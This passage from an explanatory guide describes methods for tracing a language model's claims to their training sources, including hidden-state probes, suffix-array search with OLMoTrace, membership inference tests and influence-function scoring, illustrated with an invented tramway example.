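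Calculating the score requires correct answers to every neighbouring question, which may not exist for a niche subject. An investigator can instead measure how consistent the model's answers are with one another, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. A low score doesn't rule out a belief in the weights, because a model might have learned one fact from one page and nothing related to it. The researchers acknowledge that models often hold specialised knowledge in this isolated form.

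### Read the route from the model's internal states

Comparing answers with search on and off cannot settle which route the model used when both were available. With an open model, the investigator can look at its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to the next token. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer rests on the prompt or on the weights. The probe computes

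*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is a weighted average of the hidden states across layers, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer came from the weights.

The probe needs training examples in which the answer is known to come from either the model's weights or the prompt. Brink and colleagues built these from Wikipedia passages for three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first tested whether each model could supply a name from a passage without being given the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to use its weights. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to take it from the prompt. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

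On examples held back from training, the linear probe had a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for both routes and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave only limited information about the route. Without further training, the probe was at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions.

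Harder tests lowered the scores. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training, and 0.72 when a passage contained the answer's exact words in an unrelated context. When the model had already learned the fact and the passage was irrelevant, the probe correctly attributed 92% of answers to the weights. When the passage also stated the fact, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. If the same holds for web search, a model that finds a page stating a claim will usually rely on that page, even if it could have made the claim without searching.

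Each model needs its own probe, and outsiders can't build one for a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The method works best on short answers that contain a clear name. The experiments used single Wikipedia passages, whereas a search may return many long pages. At best, the method shows whether an answer came from the model's memory or from retrieved text, and the specific source still has to be found.

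### Choose the trace markers

A good trace marker is a detail that stays the same across wordings and samples, rarely or never appears in answers about invented entities, and is rare on the web. "Bixonimania" was ideal because the researchers had made up the word. A year alone is a poor marker because millions of pages contain it, but a year together with an unusual name can work well.

Errors are often the best markers. Two historians who consult the same archive will both report the correct date, so a correct date is weak evidence of which one the model learned from. They are much less likely to misspell a name in the same way unless one copied the other. Several markers are better than one, particularly if they come from different parts of the suspected account.

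### An invented example

Suppose the quarry railway is the Penmoor Tramway, and a chatbot has said that it closed in 1911 after a landslip. An investigator writes five questions about its history and asks each one thirty times with search off and thirty times with search on. The investigator also makes up three tramways, checks that no web page mentions them, and asks the same questions about them with search off. The table gives the share of answers containing each detail.

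| Detail | Penmoor, search off | Invented tramways, search off | Penmoor, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed in 1911 | 88% | 2% | 95% |
| Two-foot gauge | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| Locomotive named *Little Hester* | 81% | 0% | 84% |
| Closed by a landslip | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Engineer named Thomas Reed | 14% | 12% | 13% |

The closing year and the locomotive have excesses of 86 and 81 percentage points, so the model very probably holds both beliefs in its weights. The gauge has an excess of only 6 points. It may be correct, but the model gives the same gauge for nearly every quarry tramway. The name Thomas Reed is a guess, so tracing it would waste time.

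The model gives the landslip as the cause only with search on, so the retrieved pages are probably the source. It can state the year without search, so with search on the year might come from either its training or the retrieved pages. The investigator would have to withhold the pages that mention the year to find out whether the answer depends on them.

The name *Little Hester* is the best marker for tracing what the model's weights contain back to a source. The locomotive is *Little Esther* in the builder's records, so any training document with the wrong name, *Little Hester*, is a strong lead.

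## Search the training text for the source

An investigator with a good trace marker, such as the misspelt locomotive name *Little Hester*, can search the model's training text for it. This is straightforward only for open models, whose developers publish that text. For other models, the investigator has to rely on public web archives and indirect tests, which are much less reliable.

### How an index finds a phrase

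Reading trillions of words from beginning to end for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this with a *suffix array*, an index that a program builds once and can then search almost instantly. (This is not the Liu who tested OLMo's recall in 12 languages.)

A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the toy string "aabaca", the order is:

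| Row | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The index needs only the text and the right-hand column. Suffixes with the same opening letters are next to each other, so the program finds a phrase by finding the first and last rows that begin with it. Rows 1 to 4 begin with "a", so it occurs four times. Only row 4 begins with "ac", so it occurs once, at position 4. To find these rows, the program checks the middle entry of the list, keeps the half where the phrase belongs alphabetically, and repeats. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

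Infini-gram does the same with tokens instead of letters. Its index takes up 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for the position. For RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index was about 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in about two days. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. Its searches are slower, but the smaller size makes it practical to index raw web crawls.

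### OLMoTrace

In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that develops OLMo, released a tool that automatically runs such searches on a model's answer. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

The program first finds every run of words in the answer that appears verbatim in the training text and isn't part of a longer matching run. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word. For each starting position, the program needs only one search to find where the rest of the answer, from that position on, would fall in the sorted list of the training text's suffixes. The rest of the answer is rarely there in full, but the suffix just before or just after that place shares the longest possible opening with it.

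Many of these runs are ordinary phrases, so the program keeps only the rarest. For each run it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training text:

*p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ)

A run has a low product if it is long or contains unusual words. The program keeps the runs with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. When the developers tried keeping the longest runs instead, the documents were less relevant.

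For each remaining run, the program fetches up to ten documents, choosing them at random if there are more. It merges overlapping runs and combines passages from the same document. Finally, it uses the user's question and the whole answer as a query and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours documents containing many of the query's words and gives rare words more weight.

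For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including text from later training stages. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the runs and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o judged 63.3% of the top-ranked documents relevant, and 55.1% of the top five. On an earlier version, GPT-4o's scores had agreed fairly well with a human expert's (rank correlation 0.73). But "relevant" meant only that the document was on the right topic. The conversations also came from Ai2's internal use of the models, and the results might well be worse for obscure subjects.

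OLMoTrace originally covered three OLMo models, and Ai2 extended it to the Olmo 3 family in November 2025. Ai2's *Olmo 3* also announces two updated models, Olmo 3.1, from December 2025. Ai2 began releasing Olmicro, a group of small open models, on 30 November 2026, but the announcement does not mention OLMoTrace.

Anyone can also search for a phrase of their choice through infini-gram, a free public service. Its *API Endpoint* page lists the training text of OLMo 2 and OLMoE, along with older collections such as The Pile and C4. It does not list Dolma 3, Olmo 3's training text. An investigator can run OLMoTrace on an Olmo 3 answer, but would have to build an index to count phrases in Dolma 3.

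### A procedure for niche subjects

OLMoTrace can fail badly on a niche subject. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes trying it on himself. He asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography, and the result wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. None of the documents that OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. One was a page about another man that matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

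The false claims may have been guesses with no source. But OLMoTrace could also miss a real source, because it searches for the model's wording and the model may have paraphrased the source. Searching directly for names and trace markers is better.

The investigator starts by counting the pages that name the subject, including variant spellings and, if the index is case-sensitive, variant capitalizations. Matches can outnumber pages because a phrase may occur several times on one page. If the name never occurs, the model probably guessed the claim or learned it under another name.

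The investigator next finds the pages that state the claim. The infini-gram service can count places where two terms occur within 100 tokens of each other, but the count can be unreliable for a date. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, as "1911" certainly does, the service by default examines only a random sample of 50,000 documents containing it, so it may return zero for two terms that do occur together. A niche subject has few pages, so the investigator can instead fetch all the pages that name it and read them for the claim. The investigator can then search for each trace marker to identify the pages most likely to share an origin with the model's account.

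The last job is to group the pages by site and merge near-copies. One simple method is to break each page into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words, and compare two pages *A* and *B*:

overlap = sequences in both *A* and *B* / sequences in either

If two pages each have 200 distinct sequences and share 180, the overlap is 180/220, or 0.82. A threshold of about 0.8 would merge them but keep a newspaper's paraphrase separate, which is useful because a model learns more from rewordings than from exact copies.

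Here are some invented counts for the Penmoor Tramway, now that other sites have copied and reworded the county record society's account:

| Site | Pages naming the tramway | Pages giving 1911 as the closing year | Pages with *Little Hester* | Different texts giving 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County record society | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mirror of the society's site | 9 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Local newspaper | 12 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
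| Four tourist guides | 14 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Enthusiast's site | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other sites | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 83 | 36 | 28 | 24 |

The enthusiast's site has the most pages about the tramway, but none gives the closing year, so it is not the source of that belief. The year appears in 24 different texts, which is close to the few dozen that could plausibly teach it to a model. But the newspaper and the tourist guides repeat the society's mistake about the locomotive, so they probably copied from the society or from one another. If the society's pages are the oldest, nearly all of the 24 texts go back to it. The exception is the page in the second-to-last row of the table, which gives the year without the wrong locomotive name. It could be a separate account, so the investigator should find out where its author got the date.

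### What a match leaves open

Short phrases can match by chance. If tokens occurred independently, a phrase would appear about *N* × *p* times in a collection of *N* tokens, where *p* is the product of its token frequencies. A three-token phrase whose tokens each have a frequency of one in 10,000 would appear four or five times in the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training text. A phrase of six such tokens would practically never appear. But people don't choose words independently, so longer phrases can also match the wrong source. The eight-word phrase about the software engineer matched the wrong person's biography because biographies follow a formula.

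An exact search also misses paraphrases and translations. A page that says the tramway closed "three years before the war" gives the same year as the society, but a search for "1911" would not find it. Searching for the tramway's name and reading the results catches some of these pages, but not those that call it "the old quarry line".

A match also doesn't show that the page caused the answer, as the case of Alemayehu Shumye illustrated. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat OLMoTrace's documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it. A search produces a list of possible sources, and finding out how much each one changed the model requires influence scores.

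### The trace of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Researchers have traced one nonsense phrase from old scientific papers to several commercial models, even though they could not search the models' training text. The phrase is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist, unlike scanning electron microscopy, which is standard in laboratories. Retraction Watch reported in February 2025 that nearly two dozen papers mentioned it. Investigators of scientific fraud treat such phrases as signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers.

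*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. When the pages were digitised, "vegetative" in one column of text was joined to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. It was probably not copied from the scans. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translation error could have produced the same phrase. The phrase became more common in the 2020s.

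Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original papers and checking how they continued. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For a version of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers then compared what they knew about each model's training text and concluded that the phrase most likely came through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

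The phrase is so odd that the models almost certainly learned it from a text containing the error. The evidence that this text came from Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and might have memorised a passage that GPT-2 encountered but did not retain. Common Crawl is also an archive of billions of pages, not a single site or author. The completions favour the scanned papers over the Iranian ones, because the prompts came from the scanned papers, but the test could not identify which copy the models had learned from.

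Because the prompts echoed the source's wording, this test also measured what the models had stored rather than what they believed. News articles about the error now contain the phrase too, so anyone repeating the search today would have to exclude matches published after the models were trained.

### Stand-ins for secret training text

Many developers of commercial models train on web crawls, so an investigator can search a public crawl instead of the training text itself. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lets users search seven monthly Common Crawl archives, from January to July 2025, each with 2.4 to 3.0 billion documents. For subjects in the news, *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexes 1.36 billion articles that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026. The index keeps duplicates, so a user can follow a press release or agency report from one newspaper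 to another. Its search service filters articles by site and separates the publication date from the crawl date.

A match in one of these archives shows only that a developer could have used the page, since developers discard much of what they collect. A failed search is even less informative, because the archives have gaps and a developer may have collected or licensed the missing page by another route. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, because it gives priority to sites that many other sites link to. A local history society's website could easily be missing. Infini-News is weighted towards publishers with machine-readable feeds, and its monthly volume dropped in 2023, when many news sites began blocking Common Crawl's crawler.

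Dates can rule out a page as the source more firmly than they can confirm it. If a model whose training text ends in 2024 makes the claim with search switched off, a page published in 2025 cannot be the source, although an older version of that page could be. If the claim first appears in a model released after the page, that only suggests the page is the source, because the developer may also have made the model larger or changed the rest of its training text, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Comparing models works best with several versions of similar size and a distinctive marker to trace.

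### Markers that publishers plant

A publisher who suspects that developers are copying its site can plant a marker in the text, much as mapmakers add fake streets to catch copyists. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments with canaries, copyright traps and watermarks, which all put recognisable text into training data. Bixonimania, the invented eye condition, also worked as a planted marker.

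A planted marker has one great advantage over an accidental one, which is that the publisher can make a fair comparison. Suppose it writes 100 similar sentences, picks one at random to publish, and keeps the other 99 private. If a model trained later gives the published sentence the highest probability of the 100, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. In general,

*P* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

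where *m* is the number of private sentences and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the published one.

The publisher needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. The marker must also survive the developer's filters. The publisher has to plant it before the training text is collected, so this method cannot help trace a belief that a model already holds. If the marker is a false statement, it may also mislead the site's readers.

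### Tests of whether a text was in training

*Membership tests* are meant to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most rely on the fact that training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it. But a model also assigns a high probability to simple or formulaic text it wasn't trained on.

For several years this flaw made the tests look much better than they were. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as examples of training text and articles from 2023 onwards as examples of other text, but the two groups differ in content and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the training articles without using the model, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. A test can therefore do well on this benchmark by detecting an article's age.

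Wang and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. They took a copy of a model saved partway through training and compared passages it had already trained on with passages still to come. Because developers shuffle training text before use, the passages just before and just after that point are the same kind of text. The team tried six published tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and measured each test's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The six tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

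Banaei and colleagues then measured how much of a trace one document leaves. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. Beforehand they had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by subject area, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training text. Ai2's original model, which had trained on the same text in the same order but without the insertions, served as the control. For each document *d*, the gain is

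τ(*d*) = *L*(*d*, new model) − *L*(*d*, control)

where *L* is the average log-probability per token. Subtracting the gain of the document left out from the gain of its inserted partner gives the effect of training on the document itself.

In the main group of 4,832 pairs, where each inserted document appeared once, the inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs. The average difference was 0.022 per token, so each token became about 2% more probable. This difference is clear across thousands of documents but is very weak evidence about a single one. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined version with a separate threshold for each kind of document caught 31.4%. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were much easier to detect than long papers.

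Even when the false alarm rate is low, false alarms can far outnumber correct results. If only 0.2% of 100,000 candidates were in training, the basic test would flag about 8 of those 200 documents. It would also flag about 1,000 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged would have been in training.

For scientific papers, the detection rate rose with the number of copies in the training text, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the groups with several exposures were small. After further training to turn the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

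Testing a set of documents together is far more reliable than testing one. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A website with a few dozen pages would be easier to test than a single page, if the investigator had a control model and similar pages that the model had definitely not trained on. No outsider has a control model as good as the one used in this test. When Banaei and colleagues instead used the published model from before the 50-billion-token stage as the control, they needed 87 pairs.

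The choice of comparison pages matters even more. Scientific papers that were never in the training text gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that inserted papers gained from being in it, because the new model had trained on many similar papers. When the researchers compared 13 of these outside papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. On a niche subject, suitable comparison pages may not exist. These figures come from one small model and one stage of training, so the number of documents needed for a commercial model could be quite different.

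Outsiders can examine only the answers of most commercial models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes a test that needs nothing more. The investigator gives the model the opening of a page, collects many continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real one. A long exact match is strong evidence that the page was in the training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, found that some models could reproduce entire books almost word for word, but the amount varied enormously between models and between books. Models are much less likely to reproduce a page this closely if few sites have copied it.

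Near-copies complicate all these tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it, while a lightly edited copy may carry the same information without matching the original. Even an exact continuation doesn't prove that the page was in training, as the title of *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) indicates. If a chatbot completes a paragraph from the record society's website, it may have learned the words from the newspaper that quoted them.

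## Score training documents by their influence on the answer

An influence score estimates how much one training document changed the model's probability of giving an answer. An investigator can use these scores to rank the pages found by a search, such as those that give 1911 as the Penmoor Tramway's closing year. Ranking every training document is also possible but takes far more computing power.

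### The cost of retraining

The ideal is to run a removal test on each document, retraining the model without it and measuring how much the loss on the answer rises. One retrained model per document isn't enough, because training is partly random and even two models trained on identical text differ slightly. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way of scoring documents, trained a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times to measure the effect of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024. It trained the model 50 times on the full set and 50 times without each passage.

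Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on the C4 collection, which has 365 million passages. Testing each passage once would take 365 million training runs, each using about as much compute as the original.

### The influence formula

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. The technique calculates how far the parameters would move if the document's weight changed very slightly, then extrapolates linearly to complete removal.

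Suppose that training has found the parameters θ with the lowest possible average loss over *N* documents. The gradient of the average loss is zero there, since otherwise another step would lower the loss. Now give document *m* a little extra weight, ε. The best parameters shift by a small amount Δθ, to the point where the pull of the extra weight balances the pull of everything else:

*H* Δθ + ε *g*(*m*) ≈ 0

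Here *g*(*m*) is the gradient of the loss on document *m*. *H* is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per parameter, which records how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. Solving for the shift gives

Δθ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹ *g*(*m*)

where multiplying by *H*⁻¹, the inverse of *H*, is the equivalent of dividing by *H*. If *g*(*q*) is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer to question *q*, the shift changes that loss by about

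*g*(*q*)ᵀ Δθ ≈ −ε *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*m*)

The raised T means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, which is called a dot product. Each document has a weight of 1/*N* in the average, so removing document *m* means setting ε to −1/*N*. The two minus signs cancel, and the loss on the answer rises by 1/*N* times

*I*(*m*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*m*)

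This is the influence score. A positive score means that the document made the answer more probable, so removing it should make the answer less probable. A negative score means that the document made the answer less probable. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign in their own paper, so a helpful document has a negative score there. Anyone using published code should check which convention it follows.

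### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for the answer is (1, 2). The Hessian has 1 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian leaves the first number unchanged and divides the second by 8.

| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 4) | 8 | 1 |
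| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.25 |

For document B, the plain dot product is 1 × 0 + 2 × 4 = 8, and the influence score is 1 × 0 + 2 × 4/8 = 1. Ranking the documents by plain dot product gives the order B, C, A, and ranking them by influence score reverses it to A, C, B.

The order changes because the average loss curves eight times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first. Moving the second parameter would worsen the model's predictions on many other documents, so those documents would keep it nearly in place if B were removed. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training examples. Little else in the training text depends on the first parameter, so it would move further if A were removed.

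In a real model, the first parameter might help with the history of quarry railways and the second with ordinary English sentences. Without the correction, a document could score highly just because training on it strongly changes parameters that nearly all text changes. The correction matters a good deal for niche subjects, where the relevant documents may be almost the only ones that change the parameters in a particular direction.

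If the training text contained 1,000 documents, removing A would raise the loss on the answer by about 2/1,000, or 0.002. The answer would become about 0.2% less probable.

### What the score approximates

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers of language models stop training well before that, and many sets of parameters would fit the text equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

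Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, deal with this by replacing *H* with *G* + λ*I*. *G* approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, *I* here is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and λ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The score then estimates how the answer would change if one adjusted the finished model to fit the document slightly better or worse, while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. This is a more modest goal than estimating the result of retraining.

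A document that influenced the model early in training, perhaps by changing how it organises a whole subject, could therefore get a low score. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss such effects.

### How to make the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which no computer could store or invert. The gradient for each document also has 8 billion entries, and there may be hundreds of millions of documents. The program can reduce the computation by multiplying *g*(*q*) by the inverse Hessian once per question, then taking the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. The main methods differ in how they approximate the remaining computation.

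TracIn, from 2020, drops the Hessian. A training step on document *m* moves the parameters by −η*g*(*m*), where η is the step size, so it lowers the loss on the answer by about η times the dot product of *g*(*q*) and *g*(*m*). TracIn calculates this product at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results. Early checkpoints are useful because once a model has learned a fact thoroughly, the gradients for that fact are close to zero, and a method that uses only the finished model may miss the documents the model learned it from. But TracIn doesn't correct for parameters that all text affects, so it would rank B first in the example above.

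EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the Hessian but simplifies it. It treats the model's layers as independent, which reduces the enormous table to one block per layer. It then approximates each block by combining two smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small tables have about 34 million in total. The program inverts the small tables separately. It also measures how much the gradients vary along each main direction of the approximation and uses those measurements in place of the approximation's own estimates.

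Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but only to the parameters in one type of layer. They could search only a fraction of the training text because they had to recompute every candidate document's gradient for each new batch of questions. One of their methods for choosing candidates, keyword matching, would exclude a document that shares no distinctive words with the question.

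In their results, a passage had significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. A page that says "1911 saw the closure of the Penmoor Tramway" might therefore score near zero for the question "When did the Penmoor Tramway close?" To avoid missing such pages, an investigator should also score the reversed question, "Which tramway closed in 1911?"

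TRAK, from 2023, shrinks each gradient from billions of entries to thousands by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. This is called a random projection, and it works because the dot product of two gradients stays roughly the same when both are multiplied by the same table. The Hessian shrinks too, and TRAK estimates it from how the projected gradients vary together across the documents.

TRAK also uses a different measure of how well the model predicts a token. If *p* is the probability of the correct token, the usual loss is −ln *p*, while TRAK uses the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two gradients have the same direction, but the usual one is 1 − *p* times as large, or a hundredth of the size when *p* is 0.99. If a model has learned a page so well that it confidently predicts "1911",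 that word therefore adds almost nothing to the page's score under the usual loss, and less important words determine the score. TRAK later applies a factor that pulls its scores back towards the usual loss, and the paper recommends leaving this factor out.

### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in TrackStar, which they published in October 2024. This was the method that credited the passage about Alemayehu G. Mariam with the answer about Alemayehu Shumye. For any piece of text *z*, whether a training passage or a question with its answer, TrackStar computes

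*G*(*z*) = *R*^(−1/2) *P* [*g*(*z*)/√*V*]

and then divides *G*(*z*) by its own length. The score of a passage is the dot product of its result with the result for the question. (This *G* is a corrected gradient and has nothing to do with the table *G* in EK-FAC.) The calculation has five steps:

1. The program computes the gradient *g*(*z*) for nearly all of the model's parameters. For a question, it counts only the loss on the answer's tokens. For a training passage, it counts every token.
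2. It divides each entry of the gradient by √*V*, where *V* is the typical squared size of the gradient for that parameter. This prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. The optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the parameters, already keeps these figures, so the correction costs almost nothing.
3. It multiplies the result by *P*, a random projection that reduces billions of entries to 65,536.
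4. It multiplies by *R*^(−1/2), where *R* is a stand-in for the Hessian. Both the passage and the question get half of the correction, so their dot product contains all of it.
5. It scales the result to a length of 1, so a passage cannot score highly just because its gradient is large.

The table *R* is a mixture of two others:

*R* = λ*R*(questions) + (1 − λ)*R*(training)

The training part describes how gradients vary across ordinary passages, as in TRAK. The question part describes how they vary across the test questions, which often shared a template such as "is located in the following country". Without the question part, passages that only resembled the template kept ranking near the top. Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 when they searched C4. This setting weakened about 1,000 of the 65,536 dimensions, mostly ones the questions had in common.

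The final scaling can change the ranking again. In the two-parameter example, with the same Hessian and every gradient scaled to a length of 1, C scores 0.96, A 0.82 and B 0.58. C ranks first because its corrected gradient points in nearly the same direction as the answer's, although A's is longer. Long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients, and the scaling largely removed them from the results on C4. The scaled score measures how closely a passage's gradient matches the answer's, but it no longer estimates how much the loss would rise without the passage.

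With the projection, researchers can compute each passage's gradient once, store it, and reuse it for every later question. Chang and colleagues did this for all of C4, about 160 billion tokens, with no keyword filter. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

Repetitive passages can still score too highly, because the gradients of all their tokens add up. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, the third-ranked passage was a web page that repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for a fact usually lies in a handful of tokens, and suggest averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On their test data, this worked best when combined with the log-odds.

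### Nudge the model and watch the training text

The influence formula gives the same score when the document and the question are swapped, so one can score a document by measuring how learning the answer changes the model's predictions of that document. This avoids computing a gradient for every document.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start with two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make its own answer more probable, and the other for ten steps to make the same answer less probable. Both use small steps that mostly spare the parameters on which the rest of the training text depends. The program then runs every training passage through both copies and computes

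score = |*L*(*m*, θ₋) − *L*(*m*, θ₊)|

where *L*(*m*, θ₋) is the loss on passage *m* after the nudge towards the answer, and *L*(*m*, θ₊) is the loss after the nudge away from it. If learning or unlearning the answer makes a big difference to how well the model predicts a passage, the passage probably helped to produce the answer.

For example, a small model trained on Wikipedia summaries wrote that ancient Rome was a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked passage, from the article *Outline of Ancient Rome*, contained the same phrase. The method can also measure the change for each token, and the change was largest for the tokens in that phrase.

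The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign, so a passage that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. Suppose a page says the Penmoor Tramway closed in 1913. Nudging the model towards "1911" would make that page harder to predict, which might give the page a high score. An investigator who wants to know where "1911" came from should therefore leave out the bars and subtract in the opposite order, *L*(*m*, θ₊) − *L*(*m*, θ₋). Supporting passages then have positive scores, as in the original formula.

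Berdoz and colleagues tested the method only on GPT-2-type models, the larger of which was trained on 230 million tokens. Every new question requires two passes through the whole training text, which they consider impractical for commercial models.

### Why copies mislead

All these methods score one document at a time, so they badly underestimate the influence of text that appears in many copies. Suppose that ten copies of a page give the tramway's closing year, and that a model trained on *n* copies gives that year with a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1). The formula is invented, but its general shape is right, because each extra copy adds less than the one before. Removing any one of the ten copies lowers the probability only from 0.909 to 0.900, so each copy looks unimportant. The ten individual effects add up to a fall of about 0.09, but removing all ten copies would reduce the probability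 to zero.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. They measured a record's influence on itself by comparing its loss in the models trained on it with its loss in the others. Some records were unique, while others belonged to groups of five near-copies, in which four of the answers had one token replaced at random.

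Unique records had an average influence on themselves of 1.410, compared with 0.495 for records with near-copies. But the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much more closely, scoring 0.363 on a standard measure of overlapping wording, compared with 0.070 for the unique ones. So a record can have less influence of its own when the model has learned its content better.

The pattern of scores can reveal near-copies. The highest influence score was about nine times the second highest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. If several documents have nearly equal scores at the top of a ranking, an investigator should check whether they are copies before concluding that the belief has many sources.

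Influence methods can also miss relevant documents when many of them state the same fact in different words. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each one. When they increased that number from one to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

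### Score whole sources

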